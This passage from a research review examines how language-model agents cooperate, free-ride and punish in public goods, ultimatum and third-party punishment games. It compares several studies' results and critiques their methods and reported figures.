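| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
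| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

Teo's human benchmark, taken from published experiments, is a rise of about 12 tokens, from 3.0 to 15.2. No model size came near that. It is less certain that fines lowered contributions, because renaming the sanction changed contributions by more than the fines did. At four model sizes, Teo called the sanction a "punishment", a "deduction", a "fee" or "points", with the same cost and effect each time. The 14-billion model contributed 5.9 tokens in the last round under "points" and 10.7 under "punishment", a gap twice as large as any difference in the table. Under "fee", the 7-billion model contributed 16.0 tokens, slightly more than without fines.

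No label consistently raised or lowered contributions across sizes. Teo concludes that the cost of the sanction, not its name, lowers contributions. But the results are erratic and he reports no margins of error, so it is safer to conclude only that fines didn't help.

The models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters punished high contributors more than low ones, while the 32-billion model did the reverse. The smaller models' behavior resembles the antisocial punishment that Herrmann and colleagues found in some cities, although they compared each target's contribution with the punisher's, which Teo's slope doesn't do. Teo suggests that the models single out the most conspicuous contributor from the start, since two of the round-one slopes exceed 1. The 7-billion model doesn't fit this explanation, because it began by punishing low contributors, even though it punished high ones more over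 the whole game. Teo treats the targeting results as secondary because the slopes also change with the wording.

Teo's program also had trouble parsing the agents' free-text replies and recorded a fine of zero whenever it could not find a number, so the true amount of punishment was probably higher. Teo argues that this hardly affects the slopes, but zeros scattered at random would flatten them. The draft has a single author and covers one older model family.

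### What the agents could know about the fines

Teo also tested whether the agents take revenge, as Herrmann and colleagues saw people do, by correlating the punishment an agent received in one round with the punishment it sent in the next. The correlation was between −0.13 and +0.12 at every size, and he concludes that the agents do not retaliate.

A simpler explanation for the lack of retaliation is that the agents may not have known they had been fined. Teo describes his appendix as containing every prompt the agents received, and the punishment prompt there lists only the current round's contributions, with no history and no fines received.

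The contribution prompts have a similar gap. They explain the pot and list past contributions and earnings, but do not mention a punishment stage. If the appendix is complete, an agent deciding what to contribute could notice fines only as an unexplained drop in its earnings. It might reasonably conclude that the pot gives a poor return and contribute less. In that case, the threat of punishment, which accounted for much of the effect in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, could not have influenced contributions.

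### A wider set of small models

Teo's result also appears in models other than Qwen 2.5. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* covers the same game, with the same group size, return per token and price of fines, for twelve models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Eleven completed enough games without fines to compare the first round with the last. Contributions rose in seven, stayed the same in three and declined only in Qwen3-32B, which went from 3 tokens to none.

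Adding punishment lowered last-round contributions in four of the nine models for which the comparison was possible, by up to 10.6 tokens out of 20. In the median model, agents bought punishment in 97 per cent of games, and the median spending was 2.5 points per agent per round.

Models that spent more on punishment tended to have larger falls in contributions (a rank correlation of −0.84). Raad Bin Tareaf, the benchmark's author, infers that groups of agents respond to punishment in the opposite way to people. However, the correlation compares different models, not the same agents before and after a fine. Causation could also run the other way, since agents have more free-riders to punish when contributions fall.

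Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B agents never punished, and their contributions did not change when punishment became available. Without punishment, every Qwen3-8B agent already gave 20 tokens in the first and last rounds, and every Qwen3-14B agent gave 10. As with the o3-mini agents that all gave 10, no agent stood out as a target for punishment.

### Lessons from simpler games

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) tried to prepare agents for a ten-round game with punishment by having them play simpler games first. Each group had four agents, one each running Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. The return per token and the price of fines were the same as in Teo's game, but the prompt told each agent to maximise its own score, whereas Teo's was neutral.

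In the full curriculum, the agents first played a two-player prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They then played a four-player version, followed by a short public goods game without fines. After each game, another model, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote a short strategic lesson from the record, and the program placed it at the top of the agents' later prompts.

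| Preparation | Average payoff in the final game |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| Short public goods game only | 199.0 |
| Simpler games in random order | 182.0 |
| Full curriculum | 153.6 |
| Full curriculum, with neutral lessons | 251.1 |

The full curriculum reduced payoffs by 27.4 per cent. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute this to "learned pessimism". Cooperation tends to break down near the end of a three-round game, and some of the lessons recommended defecting from the first round. Agents then applied this advice to a longer game in which they could punish defectors. When the researchers replaced the lessons with generic advice, such as to consider the options carefully, payoffs rose to 251.1. The share of classified explanations that showed pessimistic reasoning fell from 62 per cent to below 5 per cent.

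Pessimism explains low contributions, but it can't explain a payoff of 153.6. Agents that contributed nothing and punished nobody would each have finished with 200 tokens. With $\bar{c}$ for the mean contribution per round and $\bar{p}$ for the mean punishment tokens sent, the payoff over ten rounds is

$$\bar{\pi} = 200 + 6\,\bar{c} - 40\,\bar{p}.$$

A payoff of 153.6 therefore means that each agent spent at least 1.16 tokens a round on punishment, even if nobody contributed anything. The lessons evidently did not stop the agents from punishing.

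The smaller differences between the conditions are less reliable. Agents carried only the lessons from one game to the next, so those with neutral lessons knew little more than those with no preparation, yet they earned 39 tokens more. A separate experiment on communication appears to include the same game without preparation, but the payoff there was 184.4 instead of 211.7. That gap is almost as large as the loss from playing the simpler games in random order.

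In the communication experiment, each agent could broadcast one word before contributing. The contribution rate rose from 48 to 71 per cent, but payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5. If the rate is the share of tokens contributed, the formula implies that punishment rose from about 1.8 to 3.9 tokens per agent per round. Madmoun and Lahlou report that agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

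With a multiplier of 4, by contrast, agents that could broadcast a word contributed everything. But in a group of four, this multiplier returns each token in full to the agent that contributed it, so agents lose nothing by contributing and there is no dilemma. The reported payoff of 480 tokens also doesn't match the stated rules, under which full contribution without fines would earn 800.

### Trust, gossip and exclusion

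Punishing can also benefit the punisher by making others trust them. Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) tested this with GPT-4o in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, following a 2016 human experiment by Jordan and colleagues. An agent watches another player keep all of a $10 endowment and can pay $2 to take $6 from that player. A newcomer then decides how much money to entrust to the agent. The experimenter triples the amount, and the agent decides how much to give back.

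At first, every agent punished, so Cross and colleagues gave the agents personas to create differences between them. These were short fictional biographies that ranged from an altruistic charity director to an executive interested only in personal gain. Some agents then stopped punishing, but newcomers still trusted punishers and non-punishers about equally, sending them 48.5 and 48.0 per cent of their money respectively. The newcomers began to distinguish between them only when the researchers also prompted them to consider what kind of person the other player was and how that player might respond, which psychologists call theory of mind.

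The team calls agents given both personas and theory-of-mind prompts "social" agents. Newcomers of this type sent 50.0 per cent to punishers and 41.0 per cent to others, compared with 61.9 and 45.5 per cent among people. Punishers also returned more of the money than non-punishers, 55.0 against 45.0 per cent, as they had in the human experiment. This second match is less impressive because the prompts gave each persona a stated tendency to cooperate, which could affect both punishing and returning money. The share of agents that punished fell from 64.8 to 48.9 per cent when they knew that nobody would learn of their decision, so reputation did not seem to be their only reason for punishing.

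Cross and colleagues then used a public goods game based on an experiment by Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014). Players in groups of four each received 10 points per round, and the return per token was 0.5. Players changed groups after every round, so they could not build a history with the same partners. Everyone played six rounds under each of three sets of rules. The basic game had no sanctions. In the gossip game, players could send an anonymous note about a group member to that person's next partners. The exclusion game added a vote before each round, and anyone with at least two votes against them sat out the round and earned nothing.

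Players must pay to fine a free-rider, which creates a second dilemma over who will pay, but they can exclude one at no cost. If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the contributors earn 15 points each and the free-rider earns 25. If the contributors exclude the free-rider, the multiplier drops from 2 to 1.5 and they still earn 15 each.

The next table gives the average total contribution over six rounds, out of a possible 60 points.

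| Players | Basic | Gossip | Gossip and exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 17.5 | 29.8 | 42.9 |
| "Social" agents | 27.4 | 35.5 | 36.7 |
| "Social" agents with a strategy prompt | 12.5 | 30.4 | 35.8 |
| Agents without personas or theory-of-mind prompts | 24.5 | 31.9 | 32.4 |

Gossip raised contributions among the social agents, but adding exclusion raised them by only 1.1 points more, compared with 13.1 among people. The agents' contributions also did not decline in the basic game. Personas and theory-of-mind prompts mattered less here than in the trust experiment, since gossip raised contributions by about 7 points even without either.

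The team then added a prompt that told the agents to focus on "selfishly maximizing" their own long-term earnings and to adjust their strategy during the game. With this prompt, contributions in the basic game declined, as they do among people, and exclusion added a clear 5.4 points to the effect of gossip. Asking the agents about their emotions instead did not produce these effects. Because the team tried several sets of prompts and kept the one that best matched the human results, the match is weak evidence that the agents reason as people do. The results do show that the same model can respond to exclusion strongly or hardly at all, depending on its instructions.

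### Why the fines fail

One possible reason is that much of the benefit of punishment in people comes from preventing a collapse in contributions, and most of these models' contributions never collapse. Cross and colleagues' results support this. When the strategy prompt lowered contributions in the basic game, the combined gain from gossip and exclusion rose from 9.3 to 23.2 points, close to the human gain of 25.4. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because fines did not help Teo's 32-billion-parameter model even though it gave only 8.0 of its 20 tokens in the last round without them, which left room for the full human gain.

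In another study, contributions declined even though agents could fine one another throughout. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, ran a version of Fehr and Gächter's game with four models and 268 combinations of model and prompt wording. The share of decisions in which agents contributed anything fell from 88.6 per cent in the first three rounds to 79.2 per cent in the last three. The team did not run this fixed-group game without punishment, where the decline might have been steeper.

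Badly aimed fines are another possible explanation. In Liu and colleagues' games, 52 per cent of punishment hit players who had contributed at least their group's average, roughly what random fining might produce. Such fines give an agent little reason to contribute more. A Qwen agent in Madmoun and Lahlou's game complained of heavy fines despite contributing about as much as the others, and decided to contribute nothing in the last round. Poor aim doesn't explain all of Teo's results either. His 32-billion-parameter model mainly punished low contributors without any gain, and the largest fall came from the 3-billion-parameter model, whose fines favoured neither high nor low contributors.

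The agents may also fail to change their behaviour after a fine. Liu and colleagues found that agents that had just been fined contributed no more in the next round than agents that had not. This compares contribution levels rather than changes, so it could miss a free-rider that raised its contribution to match the others. But about half the fines went to players who had contributed at or above the average, so such increases are unlikely to hide a large effect.

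The team also tested the effect of more punishment directly by adding a sentence to every agent's profile saying that the agent was willing to spend to make a point. Fines per game rose from 6.7 to about 22, while the contribution rate (the share of decisions in which an agent contributed anything) fell by 2.7 percentage points. But the average contribution rose by 1.45 tokens, so the extra fines may have made contributors more generous. The sentence itself could also have had this effect, since every agent read it before contributing. A different sentence, about contributing what one expects from others, raised the contribution rate by 12.0 points and reduced the number of fines.

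Agents can respond to what others do. When Teo told the 32-billion-parameter model how much the other players would contribute, it gave between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens more for each additional token from them, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 typically for people who cooperate conditionally. The smaller models he tested this way responded less. In Teo's games, missing information about the fines is therefore at least as plausible an explanation as an inability to learn from them. In Liu and colleagues' games, poorly targeted punishment is the better-supported explanation.

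Controlling who receives the fines would separate poor targeting from a failure to learn, but none of these studies does so. An experimenter could have a program impose the same number of fines either on the lowest contributors or at random, and tell each agent what it had lost and why. If contributions rose only when the fines hit low contributors, poor targeting would be the problem. If they rose in neither case, even among agents whose contributions otherwise decline, the agents would be failing to respond to punishment itself.

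## Single decisions to punish a selfish player

In a game of many rounds, an agent that fines a free-rider may be trying to raise later contributions, retaliating for an earlier fine, or objecting to selfishness. Experimenters can narrow down the motive by ending the game after one decision. The punisher then cannot benefit in later rounds, so an agent that still pays to fine a free-rider is willing to bear a cost for enforcement alone.

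Three short games measure players' willingness to punish selfishness. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. In second-party punishment, the victim of a selfish act can pay to reduce the offender's earnings. In third-party punishment, an onlooker who lost nothing can pay to do the same.

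### Thinking before contributing

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used all three games to test whether reasoning makes models less willing to punish, and three other games to test whether it makes them less willing to cooperate. They took the title from a 2012 study by David Rand and colleagues, who found that people contributed more when they decided quickly. Later experiments testing this in people have had mixed results.

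The first experiment measured only contributions. GPT-4o played a single round of a public goods game in a group of four. Each player had 100 points and could contribute all of them or none. The pot was doubled and split equally, so a contributor got back only 50 of their own 100 points. The researchers ran each version 100 times.

GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of trials when it answered directly. When the researchers made it write out five or six reasoning steps first, the rate fell by about 60 per cent, and with 15 steps it was 33 per cent. They also tested a reflection prompt, which showed GPT-4o its first answer and asked it to consider the outcomes and respond again. This cut the rate by 57.7 per cent, to roughly 40 per cent of trials.

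The reflection result is weaker evidence than the written-reasoning result. Asking a model to answer again can suggest that its first answer was wrong, and when nearly every first answer is to contribute, almost any changed answer lowers the contribution rate. The written-reasoning result avoids this problem because GPT-4o answered only once. It also can't be noise, since random choices would produce a rate of 50 per cent and the observed rate was 33. In one example with five reasoning steps, GPT-4o ended by accounting for uncertainty and maximising its own interest. The prompt hadn't set that goal, so GPT-4o introduced it while reasoning.

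### Ten models and three ways to punish

Li and Shirado then compared reasoning and conventional models from five families, again with 100 trials for each model in each game. In the ultimatum game, the model stated the lowest offer out of 100 points that it would accept. In the other two punishment games, it could give up 6 points to take 30 from the offender, or do nothing.

The table shows each conventional model's result first, then its reasoning counterpart's. For Claude and Qwen, both results come from the same model, first with thinking mode off and then with it on.

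| Models | Contributed to the pot | Lowest acceptable offer | Punished as victim | Punished as onlooker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 96%, 20% | 10.0, 6.8 | 13%, 4% | 98%, 59% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, Flash-Thinking | 100%, 2% | 9.2, 7.6 | 100%, 74% | 100%, 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 23%, 0% | 10.0, 21.9 | 90%, 79% | 95%, 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99%, 93% | 20.1, 22.1 | 92%, 74% | 97%, 100% |
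| Qwen3-30B | 64%, 0% | 27.5, 21.2 | 96%, 57% | 100%, 59% |

The reasoning models contributed less in every family. They also cooperated less in the other two cooperation games, the prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of 100 points to give away. The size of the effect varied widely, even between the two models tested with thinking both off and on. In the prisoner's dilemma, thinking reduced Qwen's cooperation from 100 per cent to zero but Claude's only from 100 to 96.

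Li and Shirado write in the abstract that reasoning models "consistently reduce cooperation and norm enforcement", but the claim about norm enforcement is too strong. All five reasoning models punished less often as victims. As onlookers, three punished less often and two slightly more often, and those two also demanded higher offers in the ultimatum game. Li and Shirado acknowledge in the body of the paper that the effect on punishment varies between games and models.

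Reasoning also reduced contributions far more than it reduced punishment. Averaged over the five families, contributions fell from 76 to 23 per cent, while punishment by onlookers fell from 98 to 80 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 never contributed but always punished as an onlooker. Much of this difference may arise because a player loses 50 points on balance by contributing and only 6 by punishing. A model that gives a little weight to fairness and a lot to its own points could reasonably punish but not contribute.

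GPT-4o also punished far more often as an onlooker (98 per cent of trials) than as a victim (13 per cent), a much larger gap than the one between GPT-4o and o1 in either role. But the games differ in more than role. In the onlooker's game, the offender gains 30 points by taking from someone else, and the fine cancels that gain exactly. In the victim's game, the model gives its partner 50 points, which the experimenter doubles, and the partner gives nothing. The partner then has 200 points, or 170 after the fine, compared with 150 if both had given. Selfishness is therefore still profitable after the fine, so a model that calculates the payoffs might not impose it.

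These games weren't strictly one-shot, because the prompts described future interaction as "uncertain". A model could therefore have punished a selfish player to get better treatment later. But a victim has more to gain from this than an onlooker, and none of the ten models punished more often as a victim than as an onlooker. The prospect of better treatment probably explains little of the punishment.

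The order of the options is a bigger concern. Contributing and punishing were always Option A, so a model that tends to pick the first option would look both cooperative and punitive. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf found that swapping the order of two actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Li and Shirado recommend randomising the order in future work. A general preference for Option A could have raised some of the rates near 100 per cent, but it can't explain GPT-4o's 13 per cent punishment rate as a victim or DeepSeek-V3's 3 per cent cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma.

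### Mixed groups over ten rounds

In the third experiment, groups of four agents played the public goods game for ten rounds. Li and Shirado ran 100 games with each of the five possible mixes of GPT-4o and o1. The agents saw everyone's earlier choices and earnings but could not punish one another.

Groups of four GPT-4o agents kept contributing at a high rate, while groups of four o1 agents contributed about 20 per cent of the time. The more o1 agents a group had, the less it earned. In mixed groups, GPT-4o agents gradually contributed less and o1 agents slightly more. Groups with two of each began by contributing 57.5 per cent of the time and settled below 50 per cent. At least in the early rounds, the o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions.

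The paper reports average total payoffs of 3,932 points for groups of GPT-4o agents and 740 for groups of o1 agents. Under the stated rules, four players who never contributed would keep 4,000 points between them over ten rounds, which is more than either reported total. The figures make sense if they exclude the initial endowments and count only the points added by contributing. Each contribution of 100 points adds 100 to the group's total, and a group makes 40 decisions in ten rounds, so the most it can add is 4,000. On this reading, GPT-4o agents contributed in 98 per cent of decisions and o1 agents in 18.5 per cent, which fits the reported rates. With endowments included, the totals would be 7,932 and 4,740, and the GPT-4o groups would have earned about 1.7 times as much as the o1 groups, rather than five times as much.

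Li and Shirado suggest in an earlier version of the paper that models give spontaneously because developers train them to reflect human prosocial values. They trace the "calculated greed" to reasoning techniques first developed to beat people at games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. Their experiments don't test either explanation. Thinking had little effect on Claude's contributions, so training a model to reason doesn't inevitably make it greedy.

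### People and models as onlookers

None of these experiments included people, so we can't judge from them whether a model that punishes in 59 per cent of trials is lenient or harsh by human standards. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on third-party punishment. They recruited 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults and created a matching set of 1,017 agents with each of two conventional models, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each agent received one participant's profile, including age, gender and questionnaire scores for traits such as sensitivity to injustice.

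Every person and agent played 60 rounds as an onlooker. In each round, one player divided 30 points with another, who had no say. The division ranged from 15:15 to 20:10 in the divider's favour. The onlooker had 10 points and could pay a set price to reduce the divider's earnings to zero, leaving the recipient's share unchanged. The price varied from 0 to 9 points, and the 60 rounds covered every combination of the six divisions and ten prices. The two players were new each time, so punishing a divider could not earn the onlooker better treatment in later rounds.

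Punishing never makes the two players more equal in this design. After a 16:14 division, punishment leaves the divider with nothing and the recipient with 14, so the gap grows from 2 points to 14. Even after a 20:10 division, the gap is 10 points whether or not the onlooker punishes. An onlooker who only wanted the two players to end up equal would therefore have no reason to pay. Paying makes sense only to someone who thinks the divider deserves to lose the money.

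All four models punished more often than people did. In Liu, Dai and colleagues' analysis, the odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, 35 times as high for GPT-3.5 and 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. Because these are ratios of odds, the punishment rates differ by a smaller factor. If people punished in half of the cases, for example, odds 12 times as high would mean a rate of about 92 per cent.

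People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as the price of punishing rose. The models accepted 15:15, but their punishment jumped at 16:14 and stayed high for every more unequal division. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they described an equal split as one that may be fair and other splits as "not absolutely fair". People read similar instructions and still responded gradually, but a language model may treat this wording as a rule.

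Price had less influence on the models. To measure its influence, the team trained a separate program to predict each group's decisions, then calculated how much the price changed the predictions. A negative score in the middle column below means that higher prices discouraged punishment. The last column shows the correlation between punishment and the feelings that people and agents reported about the division, after controlling for price. A more negative correlation means a stronger link between unpleasant feelings and punishment.

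| Players | Influence of price | Correlation between pleasant feelings and punishment |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.286 | −0.19 |
| o3-mini | −0.229 | −0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.182 | −0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.091 | −0.44 |
| GPT-3.5 | +0.142 | −0.10 |

The two reasoning models responded to the price of punishing most like people did. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing was more expensive. Price affected people's decisions even though they had almost nothing at stake. A point was worth 0.01 yuan, so imposing the most expensive fine cost them less than 0.1 yuan.

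### What a model's reported emotions can show

Liu, Dai and colleagues had people and agents rate their emotions on two scales from −100 to +100, one for how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling was and one for how calm or intense it was. People clicked on a grid, and agents wrote the numbers. Both gave one rating for the division and another for how they felt after their decision. After unfair divisions, the models' ratings were 19 to 48 points more negative than people's. All the models except GPT-3.5 also reported a larger improvement after punishing than people did.

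A language model's rating of its feelings is text it has generated. The rating shows that the model can match an unfair division to the feeling people usually describe. If the model then punishes, its choice is consistent with its rating, but the two would also be consistent if the model were completing a familiar story about an indignant bystander. The prompt outlined that story in every round, with a sample answer that gave an unpleasant feeling of −33, a decision to punish and a pleasant feeling of +24 afterwards.

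The team also tested causation by running the agents again without the questions about emotion. Punishment fell, so asking about feelings changes what the models do. The questions raised punishment more in GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 than in people, and by about the same amount in o3-mini as in people. Among people, answering arithmetic problems on the same grid did not raise punishment, so their increase came from the emotional content and not from the extra task. The paper does not report this comparison for the models.

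Liu, Dai and colleagues conclude that the decisions may arise from an intermediate emotional state, and that the experiment rules out a pattern inherited from training text. The experiment doesn't rule that out, because training text often shows people describing their anger and then acting on it, and a model that has just written a strongly negative rating could punish simply by continuing that pattern. The experiment shows that a question about emotion can cause punishment. To show that an emotion-like state causes it, researchers would have to find such a state inside the model, change it directly and see whether the decision changed. The team proposes looking for one in future work.

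The questions also complicate the comparison with people, because everyone in the main experiment had to answer them. They increased punishment more in GPT-3.5 than in people, and this difference was larger than GPT-3.5's whole lead over people in the main experiment. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was about a quarter of the lead, and for o3-mini it was almost none of it. These proportions are rough, because only 76 people took part in this test and they saw much more unequal divisions than the agents did. Still, o3-mini's greater readiness to punish doesn't seem to depend on being asked how it feels.

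### Do the two studies disagree?

Li and Shirado found that reasoning often makes models punish less, and Liu, Dai and colleagues found that reasoning models punish more than people. These findings are compatible, because a reasoning model can punish less than a conventional model but more than a person. The studies also differ in almost everything else that could affect punishment.

| | Li and Shirado | Liu, Dai and colleagues |
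|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | Conventional model from the same family | People |
| Role of the punisher | Victim or onlooker | Onlooker |
| Selfish act | Giving nothing to a partner who gave 50 points, or taking 30 points from someone who loses 50 | Keeping 16 to 20 of 30 points |
| Price of punishing | 6 points, from a balance of 50 or 100 | 0 to 9 points, from a balance of 10 |
| Loss to the offender | 30 points | All earnings from the round |
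| Added to the prompt | Nothing | A personal profile and questions about feelings |

The DeepSeek models are the only pair that appears in both studies, though possibly in different versions, and their results do seem to conflict. As an onlooker, R1 punished slightly more often than V3 in Li and Shirado's game. *Outraged AI* gives two inconsistent figures for V3, one implying that it punished much more than R1 and the other that it punished much less. The first fits better with the paper's description of V3 as almost insensitive to price. If it is right, price could explain why the two studies rank the models differently. When a fine costs 6 per cent of the punisher's points and the offence is outright theft, both models punish almost every time. When the price can reach 90 per cent, a model that is sensitive to price will punish less often than one that isn't.

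Bin Tareaf also found a reasoning model that responded to incentives when most other models didn't. He showed twelve small models a fixed range of ultimatum offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100, then changed the rules so that rejecting an offer earned the player 40 points. To maximize its points, a player should then have rejected any offer below 40. Only the one model trained to reason set its cut-off at 40. Two others moved their cut-offs part of the way towards 40, two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three never had a clear cut-off. One reasoning model is weak evidence, but the result agrees with the price results in *Outraged AI*.

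Three claims are therefore compatible with both studies. Reasoning usually makes a model less willing to punish someone who has wronged it. Reasoning models respond to the price of punishing more than conventional models do, though less than people do. As onlookers, at least two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, punish mild unfairness more readily than people do. The broader claims that reasoning suppresses enforcement and that language models are strict enforcers do not hold across model families, roles and prices.

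### From one decision to many rounds

A model that punishes in a single scenario may not do so in a repeated public goods game. The model is the only one who can punish in the onlooker's game, but in a group it can leave punishment to others, which is called second-order free-riding. A punisher in a repeated game also pays again in every round in which someone free-rides.

The single scenarios also identify the offender and offer a choice between one fixed fine and doing nothing. In a repeated game, an agent has to decide whether a contribution of 8 tokens out of 20 is low enough to punish and how much to spend, and the target may retaliate. The badly aimed fines in fixed groups suggest that models have trouble choosing whom to punish, which a scenario with one obvious offender doesn't test.

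Another problem is that the prompt in the victim's game states that the model gave its partner 50 points, rather than letting it choose. Qwen3-30B with thinking switched on punished in 57 per cent of these trials, but it never contributed to a pot or cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. If it made its own choices, it would seldom be a generous player whom a partner had exploited. In a repeated game, it would more often be a free-rider deciding whether to fine another free-rider, which is a different decision and can count as antisocial punishment.

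Li and Shirado cite research showing that people behave consistently across games of cooperation and punishment, and that their behaviour in these games correlates with how they act outside the laboratory. Models can be much less consistent from one punishment game to another. GPT-4o punished 98 per cent of the time as an onlooker but only 13 per cent as a victim. Models' contributions don't carry over reliably between games either. DeepSeek-V3 contributed in only 23 per cent of Li and Shirado's single rounds, but gave most of its tokens in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' repeated game.

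o3-mini was just as inconsistent. In *Outraged AI*, it punished unfair strangers more readily than people did, but in the repeated game its agents ranged from imposing no fines to punishing heavily.

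## Whether later models free-ride when nobody can sanction

Sanctions can raise contributions only in a group whose members would otherwise hold back, so their value depends on how agents behave without fines or rewards. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not test this, but several studies from 2026 did, with newer models. The results don't fit a simple link between reasoning and free-riding. Some reasoning models cooperate more than most conventional ones, and nearly all the newer models free-ride in single-round games, with or without reasoning.

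### Twenty-five models in ten dilemmas

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) has the widest comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers and 38 games. Ten are cooperation games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games with different returns per token, a commons game, a shared restaurant bill and a bar that is only worth visiting when it isn't crowded. Most games last ten rounds. The prompt states the number of rounds, so agents know which round is the last.

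Each model has one cooperation rate, averaged over all ten games. The rates range from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, the 48-fold spread cited in the paper's abstract. The ratio is so large mainly because the lowest rate is close to zero. Opus cooperated about 11 times as often as GPT-5 Mini, which had the second-lowest rate at 6.3 per cent. The averages combine contributions to a pot with two-player choices, so they don't measure free-riding in the public goods games alone.

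Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, generation or ability to reason. The four larger Claude models do cooperate at similar rates, between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent, but OpenAI's eight models range from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent and Google's six from 8.3 to 56.8. Across the 25 listed rates, the developer accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance. Grouping the same models at random, with the same group sizes, would account for 25 per cent on average, so the developer matters less than the paper's summary suggests.

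Part of the Claude models' lead also comes from their opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another, copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. The nine frontier models, including the four larger Claudes, played only the fixed strategies, once per pairing. Most models cooperate mainly with partners who have just cooperated, so a model's cooperation rate depends on its partners. Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in 72 per cent of the preceding rounds, and those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 50 per cent. After the first round, Opus cooperated about 68 per cent of the time and Haiku about 37 per cent. If Haiku had responded to each kind of move as it did but met partners as cooperative as Opus's, it would have cooperated about 51 per cent of the time, closing nearly half the gap. Opus was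 partly responsible for its partners' cooperation, though, because tit-for-tat returns the cooperation it receives.

Generations of the small models are easier to compare because these models all faced the same field of players. OpenAI's Mini models cooperated less with each generation, from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 for GPT-5 Mini. Google's Flash models cooperated more, from 8.3 per cent for version 2.0 to 28.5 for 2.5 and 56.8 for 3. Newer models as a class are therefore not consistently more or less inclined to free-ride.

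The paper's list of models makes it hard to tell whether reasoning affected cooperation. It classifies GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano as models that do not think before answering, although both reason by default in OpenAI's API. If they reasoned in these experiments, OpenAI's models became less cooperative when the company moved to reasoning models. Google made a similar move between Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 3, but its models became more cooperative.

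Knowing which round was last affected some models far more than others. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1 per cent of games in round nine and in none in round ten. GPT-4.1, a conventional model, dropped from 47.1 to 1.5 per cent, so reasoning models are not the only ones that abandon cooperation at the end. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 60.9 to 32.2 per cent, while Opus 4.6 barely changed, going from 55.6 to 56.9 per cent. Affonso thinks Opus values cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that the model may simply not apply backward induction to these choices.

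Llama-3.3-70B's results are a reason not to assume that any of these rates carry over to games with sanctions. The model contributed 18.71 of 20 tokens in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, but here it cooperated only 19.9 per cent of the time, and more often after a partner had defected than after one had cooperated. The sanctions might explain the difference, but so might the prompts, the opponents or the mix of games.

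### Four mechanisms that don't rely on fines

Tewolde and colleagues measured how far other rules could reduce free-riding. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. As a baseline, the agents played a single round of each of four dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a pricing game in which each seller gains by undercutting the other, and a three-player public goods game.

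In the public goods game, each player either keeps 1 point or contributes it to a pot that grows by half, so the return per token is 0.5. Everyone earns 1 point if nobody contributes and 1.5 if all three do. Each contribution raises the group's total by 0.5, which means that the average payoff reveals how often the agents contributed. If $q$ is the share of decisions to contribute, then

$$\bar{\pi} = 1 + 0.5\,q.$$

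Without any added mechanism, the average payoff was 1.017, which implies that the agents contributed about 3 per cent of the time. GPT-4o free-rode in roughly 80 per cent of its decisions and contributed in the other 20 per cent. Averaged over all six agents, that 20 per cent comes to about 3 per cent, so GPT-4o made almost all the contributions.

GPT-4o had contributed in 96 per cent of Li and Shirado's trials, also with a return of 0.5. Tewolde and colleagues, by contrast, told every agent to maximise its own points and had GPT-4o reason step by step. Free-riding is the correct way to follow that instruction in a single-round game. The result shows that newer models can work this out without a reasoning mode, but it is weak evidence of what they would do with no stated goal.

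The team then tested four mechanisms separately. The table gives the contribution rate implied by the payoffs in the public goods game and the share of the possible gain from cooperation that agents achieved across all four dilemmas.

| Mechanism | Contributions in the public goods game | Share of the possible gain, all four dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 7% |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners shown | 10% | 23% |
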